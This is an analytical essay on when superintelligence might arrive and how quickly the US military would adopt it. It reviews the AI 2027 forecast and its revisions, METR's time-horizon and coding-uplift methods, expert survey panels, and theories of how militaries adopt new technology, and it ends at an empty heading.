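# When superintelligence might arrive and how quickly the military would adopt it

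## What superintelligence means, and what it means for a military to adopt a technology

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and forecasters disagree, often by decades, about when anybody will. The timing matters to armed forces because a machine that could out-think every staff officer, engineer and codebreaker might decide a war. But before a military can benefit from a new technology, it has to buy it, check that it is safe, train people to use it and often reorganize whole units around it. In the United States, that work has taken years even for very simple things. When superintelligence might arrive and when soldiers might rely on it are therefore separate questions, and the answers depend a good deal on what counts as superintelligence and what counts as adoption.

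### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive work. Superintelligence would be far more capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in 2014, describing it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't meet this definition, because it can do nothing else. *AI as IA* (2025), an essay on using AI to strengthen human thinking, notes that Bostrom calls machines of that kind "domain-specific" superintelligences.

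"Greatly exceeds" is vague, and later writers have tried to define it more precisely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, uses a numerical definition. On virtually every cognitive task, the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 on a test and the best human scores 150, a superintelligence would have to score 250. The group calls a system that only equals the top experts on these tasks a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Most kinds of work have no such scale, so the numerical definition is more useful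 for conveying the size of the leap than for measuring it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill before the US Congress, sets a lower bar. It defines superintelligence to include any AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. AGI would meet this definition, so a forecaster using it would have to name an earlier date than one using the DeepMind definition, even if both expected the same technical progress.

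The uneven abilities of today's systems make the boundary harder to see. Genewein and colleagues list some of what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, had done by 2026. One constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Another translated a program of about 500,000 lines into a different programming language in under two weeks. Yet *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, failed several times to propose valid chess positions. It writes code better than people do and had already loaded software that implements the rules of chess, so it could have written a short program to check every position, but it never did.

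*Cognitive Dark Matter* attributes the failure to a lack of metacognition, meaning the ability to notice that an approach keeps failing and switch to another. Students usually manage this after a bad mark on a midterm. A system can be very good at programming and still lack this ability, because knowing how to write a check is different from realising that one is needed. Later models may well have overcome this particular failure, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term "jagged" capability to the same general pattern across leading systems. The report also warns that results in pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system will be, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. This warning matters to any buyer, including a military.

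Jaggedness also means that an army can get superhuman help before superintelligence arrives. A system that sorts satellite images faster than any analyst is worth having even if it does everything else badly.

### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

In the United States, "super intelligence" is now also the federal government's term for artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump's stated reason is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (Hindustan Times), which includes the order's full text, attributes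 the change to the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

Section 3 of the order gives the new phrase the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal statute, so the legal definition did not change. That definition is very broad. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. An email spam filter would qualify. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can enact one, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

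The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War) followed on 13 November 2026, when it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office, which supplies AI tools to the whole department, also got a new logo and web address. The department says that existing programmes, invitations to industry and partnerships continue without interruption (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes," but the renaming itself did not give anyone a new system. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new name does not mark a technological milestone. Vincent also found that the office's new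 website names only two officials, fewer than earlier versions did, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn who is responsible for a given programme.

A headline about the Pentagon's Super Intelligence may therefore refer to any kind of AI, including systems that are years old. The lower-case "superintelligence" still has its research meaning.

### How to read a forecast

Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder shows how forecasts of AI work. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, uses that name for AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Lifland put a 10% chance on arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The group has since moved its dates earlier.

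Lifland thought an Automated Coder was as likely to arrive before mid-2032, the median, as after it or never. People often misread a median as a prediction that the thing will happen in that year, which is especially misleading here because the forecast's early tail is five years long and its late tail is more than fifty. Someone who held this view in 2025 should not be very surprised if an Automated Coder arrives in 2028, or if there still isn't one in 2060.

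The same curve also gives the probability of arrival by a given date, which is more useful than the median for a question with a deadline. For the next twenty years, that probability is the share of the curve that falls before the mid-2040s. For Lifland's Automated Coder, it is between 50% and 90%.

Then there are forecasts that hold only if something else happens. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within one year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Neither number is the chance of superintelligence by any calendar date, since the clock starts only when the Automated Coder exists. To get a calendar figure one has to multiply. The chance that the Automated Coder arrives by mid-2032 *and* that superintelligence follows within three years is

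0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

or 30%, provided that superintelligence would follow an early Automated Coder as quickly as a late one. The total chance of superintelligence by mid-2035 would be at least that, because the sum leaves out some other routes, such as an Automated Coder in 2033 and a very fast sequel. Still, anybody who quoted the 60% on its own, without the "if", could give a badly inflated idea of what Lifland believed.

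### Five stages of military uptake

Dates for adoption need the same care, because an official who announces that the armed forces "have" a technology could be describing any of five situations.

The weakest sense of adoption is access, which means that people can log on to the software or draw the equipment from a store, whether or not they do. In a pilot, selected units try the technology for a limited time. A funded programme has money that continues from year to year; in the United States the firmest version is a programme of record, which has its own line in the defence budget. Regular use, which is adoption in the strict sense, means that the intended units routinely rely on the technology. A reorganised way of fighting goes further, with the military changing its doctrine, training, supply and unit structure to get the most out of the technology.

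The Pentagon says it wants the last of these. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and states that this "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows". In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a researcher who has served as an Army aviation officer, judges that the United States is still far from achieving this. Steckler finds that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes on Iran without changing how America fights.

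The stages also don't always come in order. Much of that targeting relies on the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir. American forces were already using it in war in 2026 while, as Vincent reports, the Pentagon's leaders were still pushing to make it a formal programme of record. Dating its adoption by the budget line would therefore give a later year than dating it by when soldiers began using it.

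Steckler's most telling example of delay is the US Army's fitness test, which doesn't involve AI. In 2013 the Army began work on a replacement for its old test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It piloted a six-event test in 2017 and made it official in 2022. Units had trouble with the logistics, Congress intervened, and the Army introduced a revised version in June 2025. The change took four years if measured to the pilot, nine to official use, or twelve to the revised version. All three figures are correct, so a critic and a defender of the Army could each choose the one that suits their case.

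Twelve years is not a direct guide to how long adopting AI would take, because a fitness test affects every soldier's career, which invites argument, and no enemy was forcing the pace. The case is more useful for showing why adoption was slow. The Army had to get a very large organisation to agree on a new routine and then carry it out. The test required no difficult inventions, and its equipment cost very little compared with a weapon.

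### Two theories of why adoption takes time

That kind of delay is central to the work of Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official. His book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) sets out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that how fast a military innovation spreads, and who gains from it, depends on how much money it requires and how much the organisation has to change. Sometimes a service must even change its idea of what it is for. If an innovation is expensive but fits the existing organisation, rich states adopt it and keep their lead. If it is cheap but disruptive, established powers may lose ground to younger or more flexible rivals. Few states manage to adopt an innovation that is both expensive and disruptive. Horowitz can't observe an organisation's capacity for change directly, so he estimates it from how narrowly a force defines its main task,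 how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. He includes age because he reasons that old institutions accumulate rules and people who can block change.

The aircraft carrier is one of his cases. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, and it had the shipyards to build more. But between the wars, the Royal Navy mostly regarded carrier aircraft as support for its battleships, useful for scouting and for slowing an enemy fleet down. The American and Japanese navies were quicker to work out how to make carriers the main striking force of a fleet, and they fought the major carrier battles of 1942.

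Steckler describes something similar in the US Army, whose aviators first paired helicopters with drones in Iraq in 2006. Progress then stagnated for two decades, which Steckler blames on the culture of Army aviation. If Horowitz is right, armed forces should have similar trouble adopting AI software. Copying software is cheap compared with building a warship, so money should slow adoption less than habit does.

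One objection is that the theory gives more weight to a military's ability to adopt a technology than to how badly it needs it. The same army, with the same age and traditions, may move slowly in peacetime and very fast when it is losing. Steckler's assessment partly supports this objection, since it holds that a total war against an equal opponent would lower most of the barriers to AI because political leaders would approve more money and shorter reviews. But Steckler also expects that fitting new tools into a large force would stay difficult however urgent the war, and that a country that waited for the war might have no time left to adjust. A military in urgent need of AI may therefore adopt it faster but still lack skills it failed to build beforehand.

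Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, studies adoption by whole countries. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are eventually used in almost every industry. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains more than the country that invents it, and in an essay the same year he called the opposite belief the "innovation fallacy". Spreading a technology takes large numbers of competent, ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant laboratories, as well as schools and technical standards that let those engineers apply it in thousands of routine settings.

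One of Ding's historical examples is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemicals and had superb scientific research, but the United States pulled ahead economically. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American industries, helped by a broad system of training in mechanical engineering. His argument implies that a country could own the best AI models and still lose its advantage to a rival that used slightly worse ones everywhere.

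Steckler reads Ding as showing that this capacity decides which states gain a transformative military advantage. That goes further than the book's main evidence, which concerns national economies over many decades. "Engines of Power" (2023), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, does make a military version of the argument. It uses electricity as its historical example and describes an effect on armed forces that is also broad and slow.

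The atomic bomb is a counterexample, because the United States did not have to spread nuclear physics through its army to change the balance of power. In August 1945 it used two bombs, dropped by one specially trained air group. If an invention is decisive enough, a few people can use it before diffusion matters, and superintelligence might be such an invention. Genewein and colleagues discuss a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. A modest lead could then widen faster than a rival could spread its older models. They also caution that in real systems such growth normally runs into limits and levels off, and nobody knows where those limits lie for AI research. Much may depend on the military task. Ding's argument about diffusion applies to supply planning, where improvements help only if thousands of units change how they order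 fuel and spare parts, but one office with one very good model might be enough to find a flaw in an enemy's air-defence network.

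## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known superintelligence forecast built on an explicit model. It took the form of a story that followed an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it built more and more capable AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work with Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean estimated the supply of computing power, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people before publication.

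In the AI 2027 scenario, AI speeds up AI research, starting with programming. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI writes code so well that the company improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without it. In January 2027, a newer model almost equals the best human experts at building and running experiments, and algorithmic progress rises to three times the unaided rate. The model is still mediocre at research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, and only matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's own staff. But each model helps to build the next, and taste improves too. In Alexander's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland put the whole step from automated coding to superintelligence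 at about a year.

AI 2027 is named after roughly the single most likely year in its forecast, but it says the events of that year could plausibly run five times slower or faster. It also warns that the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because the earlier part mostly extends existing trends. The later part depends on AI accelerating its own development, which nobody had seen happen when it was written.

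### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the calculations behind the scenario with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It centres on effective compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A new training method that gets the same result from a fifth of the computation therefore raises effective compute fivefold on the same hardware. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a simplified version of the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In that version, efficiency grows about fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year.

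In the full model, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of a company's coding. The company then runs experiments faster and finds better algorithms sooner, which raises effective compute again. The supply of chips slows this loop, because a team that codes ten times faster doesn't get ten times as many chips for its experiments. The loop also slows as good ideas become harder to find, since each further gain in efficiency takes more research than the last.

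The simulation has three stages. The first covers progress up to the Automated Coder. The second continues to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself without them until it reaches superintelligence and eventually whatever limits exist. The AI Futures Project's post introducing the model describes the translation from skill at AI research into skill at everything else as very rough. This is a weakness for uses such as military planning, since a system could be a brilliant AI researcher and still know little about logistics.

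How explosive the last stage is depends mainly on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and every later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The total time can then never exceed

1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 years

however many doublings there are, until physical limits stop the process. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last, the fifth alone takes about two years, and progress drags unless the company keeps adding chips. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the median ratio was 1.2. In 38% of simulations it was below 1, and in 17% it was below 0.7, the value behind the original scenario. These ratios count only improvements in research taste, so growing stocks of chips would make the real process somewhat faster.

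Kokotajlo expects research taste to improve more quickly than Lifland does. In the spring of 2026, he set the relevant parameter at 3.0 and Lifland set it at 2.1. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland calculated that using his own value in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Only some of the model's parameters rest on data, and the rest, including this one, are guesses. When the model came out, Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't trust it very much on the date of automated coding, and trusted it less on what follows.

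### Three ways of dating the Automated Coder

The first stage of the model requires an estimate of how far today's AI is from an Automated Coder. Until August 2026 this estimate came from METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and fits a curve that shows how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so an AI with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, however long the AI itself takes. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

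The horizon has grown faster than forecasters expected. After METR had tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that its own mid-January forecast of the 50% horizon for the year looked clearly too low by early March. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, though only on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check.

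Nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was one year of human work at 80% reliability, and Lifland's was 125 years. They disagree about how reliable the AI has to be and how to count a job that many people do in parallel. But when Lifland put his requirement into Kokotajlo's version of the model, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. At a constant doubling time, a 125-fold increase would take about 31 months. The delay is less than half that because both men expect the doublings to speed up.

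The forecast depends heavily on that expectation. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tried replacing it with steady exponential growth, which pushed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. With steady doublings every four months, the predicted date was 2030. Kokotajlo had other complaints about METR's measure. The people METR timed on the longer tasks were more skilled than those on the shorter ones, and because of the way METR fits its curve, an AI that gets better at some tasks can end up with a lower horizon. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and time, so he worried that METR might have to give up the measurements by 2027.

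In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the authors extrapolate uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, and the wait is

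5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

which, counted from mid-August 2026, gives May 2028.

The starting value is in dispute. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, gave answers that averaged 4x. With the other two numbers unchanged, the sum gives these dates:

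| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

Halving the starting gain adds only one doubling, or five months, so even a large disagreement about that gain moves the date by less than three years. The doubling time matters more because it affects every doubling. If it were 10 months instead of 5, a start at 2x would put the date in early 2030, and a start at 1.2x would put it in early 2032.

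The evidence for the doubling time is thin. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's programming agent and the second is a geometric mean. Employees of an AI company may also overrate its product. A constant bias would have little effect on the trend, as the authors point out, but the bias could easily have grown as the company became more excited about its models.

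The remaining method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning when it built an Automated Coder. They expected revenue growth to slow, and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Readers of the AI Futures Project blog objected that revenue can rise without any change in capability, for instance when customers pay for trial projects or suppliers finance their own buyers. It can also stall while capability grows, if several equally good companies undercut one another.

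All three methods gave Kokotajlo about the same date, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement between three independent measurements would, because all three methods feed into the same simulation of chips and research, and the same people chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift sum before he set his own uplift parameters.

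### How the dates have moved

The medians below are the authors' overall judgements, which adjust the model's output for things it leaves out. TED-AI is short for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| | April 2025 | December 2025 to January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | not yet defined | late 2029 | mid-2028 | about late 2027 |
| Kokotajlo: TED-AI | 2028 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 | November 2028 |
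| Lifland: Automated Coder | not yet defined | first half of 2032 | mid-2030 | little changed |
| Lifland: TED-AI | 2031 | January 2035 | about mid-2033 | little changed |

In April 2025 the group used the superhuman coder as its milestone, which is more demanding than the Automated Coder, and Lifland's median for it was 2030. Kokotajlo's August dates follow figures that a reader copied from the model's website. The uplift-based version there gives October 2027 for the Automated Coder, seven months earlier than the simple sum, because in the full model the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding. Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast that month, put a 60% chance on an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model had given him 70% and nearly 90%, which felt too confident to him.

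Superintelligence would come later still. In the summer of 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance of it by 2029 at about 50%, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish newspaper report of an interview. In January, news outlets around the world had reported a much later date. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, gave 2034 as the new forecast and presented it as a retreat by Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explained that the project's website showed results with Lifland's settings by default, and journalists had mistakenly compared his median with Kokotajlo's mode, the most likely year from the original scenario. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, which is still a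 substantial delay.

Most of that delay came from correcting the model. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved back by as much as five years. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old version had ignored the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and it contained a bug that inflated the early speed-up. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year, and accounting for the chips that experiments need added about another. The rest came from revised estimates of other inputs, including the growth of time horizons.

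In April 2026, the medians shifted earlier by about a year and a half, this time because of developments in AI. The time horizons METR measured were growing faster than the forecasters had expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he required from three years to one. By August, his median for TED-AI was 2028 again, as it had been when the scenario came out.

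Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Each median has stayed within about four years of where it was when the scenario appeared, but the earlier swings show how far an informed person's view can move when the evidence is surprising. A date in the 2030s would still fall well within the next twenty years, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo gave only a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Expert panels generally give later medians.

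Since August 2026 the forecasts have also been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. A law or treaty that slowed the companies down would push the real dates later, and the published numbers don't account for either. The authors admitted that they hadn't been clear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming the opposite of what their supporting documents said. So part of the difference between the earlier and later columns of the table may reflect a change in what was being forecast.

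The same group is campaigning for such a slowdown. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) summarises the plan as slowing research, making AI companies more open about their work, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

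The authors also grade the original scenario against events. In April 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August they estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which measures one includes and how one averages them. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The grading counts measures such as revenue and benchmark scores, on which the scenario has done well. It did worse on politics. The scenario had China merging its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026, which did not happen, and the public paid less attention to AI than the authors predicted, at least on the survey question they chose. The scenario also has the Pentagon buying AI slowly because of its procurement process. Until August 2026, the scenario covered only years in which humans still did most of the research, so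 keeping pace with it is little evidence about the explosion it predicts for 2027.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The forecast needs AI to speed up the whole of AI research and not just the typing of code. These can differ a great deal. METR (2026) worked through a case in which researchers produce eight times as much code as before but get no help with the rest of their job. Under a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, the speed-up is the growth in code raised to the power of the share of time that goes on coding. If that share is one half, the result is

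8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so an eightfold rise in code gives less than a threefold rise in research. The formula is also rather generous, because it lets extra code make up for a shortage of other work. If every project still needed the same amount of reading, planning and waiting, and coding simply became eight times faster, the speed-up would be 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8x.

Some evidence from real software work suggests that AI is making programmers more productive. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to judge how much work contributors did each day in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The share of contributor-days in one of the brackets for unusually large amounts of work rose from 7.3% at the end of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch calls the result suggestive, but it has no record of how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the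 models' judgements are noisy.

Research also takes judgement about what to try, and gains in coding may not carry over to that. Redwood Research expects very long time horizons only on tasks that are easy to check. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but finding out whether a training method works may take a costly experiment, which gives an AI far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. In the AI Futures Project update of August 2026, Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. The evaluation, by P-Zero Research, was unpublished at the time and covered only tasks with verifiable results, so it doesn't show how the model compares with experts on tasks that are harder to check.

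*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank IFP, reports empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far this would accelerate AI. Forecasters who follow the evidence closely still disagree about when full automation will come. Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2028, according to a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox. The Redwood post puts the probability of full automation by that date at a little under 30%, nearly double an earlier estimate of 15%.

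### Criticisms and replies

METR published its simpler model partly as a criticism of the AI Futures Model, whose 33 parameters make it hard to understand and easy to fit to past data without capturing what produced the data. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes, and changing it can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The author doubted that time horizons were defined well enough for anyone to estimate that parameter precisely.

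His own model has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. He deliberately made it cautious by assuming that capability growth never becomes faster than exponential on its own, that AI never quite automates all research, and that humans remain a bottleneck on whatever is left. With that bottleneck, automating 99% of the work multiplies research speed by at most 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. The model still reaches 99% automation in 2032 in its median run. Unless progress stalls or governments hold it back, 99% automation arrives after 2036 only if one assumes both that automation comes slowly and that ideas get much harder to find.

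The critic's own result partly supports the forecast, because removing the forecast's most doubtful component delays the predicted date by a few years, not decades. This support is limited, since METR based the simpler model on the AI Futures Model, built it in about 15 hours, and drew its inputs from educated guesses and other forecasters' models. The author himself puts little weight on the exact date. If these forecasters are all wrong about how gains in effective compute translate into the ability to do real research, all their forecasts will be wrong.

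The AI Futures Project largely accepted the complaint about time horizons. Its August update calls the method's weaknesses "huge" and says it isn't clear that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. That was the main reason the project turned to uplift, where it thinks the threshold is clearer.

Some readers thought the new line was no better. One argued that a company can't fire all its programmers until AI can work without any, and that a speed-up, however large, doesn't show that it can. The reply on the AI Futures Project blog was that AI will gradually take over the work until it does everything, so a rising speed-up is a reasonable sign of how close that point is. This is plausible for writing code. It is less convincing if people keep a small part of the work, such as deciding what the software should do, long after AI has taken over the rest, because the speed-up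 could then become very large while the programmers keep their jobs.

A related objection concerned the definition of the Automated Coder. No company will ever have to choose between firing its engineers and giving up AI, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland could disagree about whether the milestone had been reached, and no event would settle it. The AI Futures Project conceded this in a reply on its blog, but said the other definitions it had considered all seemed worse.

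## What surveys, forecasting panels and sceptics say about the next twenty years

Forecasters can also ask people what they expect instead of building a model. Surveys can reach thousands of researchers rather than a handful of modellers, and the typical researcher expects human-level AI later than Kokotajlo or Lifland does. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In one survey, two questions that should have nearly the same answer produced medians 56 years apart.

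### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts are AI scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. The experts seem to take the work seriously, since the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

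*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The milestone was a commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, relative to human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. An AI that fell short in even one occupation would not qualify. One that did qualify could still be far from superintelligence, since it would only have to beat very good professionals, not the best people alive. A footnote in the same post describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, which leaves some doubt about what panellists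 had in mind.

Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such an AI existed. The median expert said 80%. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it would. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, and their median date was 2047.

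Strictly speaking, these are forecasts of what the panel will agree on, so someone who expects the AI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2050. Such questions are easy to misreport. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to revise its first report after critics found such an error.

The institute published no arrival date from an earlier round to compare with 2050. The only question it repeated was how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups now expect AI to matter more by 2040, but these answers don't show whether they expect an earlier arrival.

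The panel was also too cautious about the near future. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon measured by METR to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Why a median of 2050 leaves a real chance by 2046

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the probability of arrival within twenty years. If the AI arrives this century, the experts put 25% on its arriving by 2039 and 50% by 2050. A straight line between those points gives a figure for 2046:

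25% + 25% × (2046 − 2039) / (2050 − 2039) ≈ 41%

This still assumes arrival before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%, so the overall probability is

0.41 × 0.80 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. The same multiplication works for the other dates.

| Arrival by | If it happens this century | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2046 | 41% | 33% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
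| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall column doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, so quoting 2050 as the experts' median without the condition overstates their confidence. Reading 2050 as "not before 2050" is a worse mistake, because the same answers imply about a one-in-three chance of arrival within the next twenty years.

This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, which perhaps no single expert gave together, and the straight line is a guess. But any curve through the published points would put the answer for 2046 between 20% and 40%. The probability of superintelligence by 2046 is lower and depends on how long it takes to follow the panel's milestone. If it took one year, the milestone would have to arrive by 2045, which has a probability of about 31%. If it took ten years, the milestone would have to arrive by 2036, which has a probability below 20%.

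Armed forces plan for events less likely than that. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that a crisis over Taiwan would need comprehensive planning even if it seemed unlikely.

### Surveys of AI researchers

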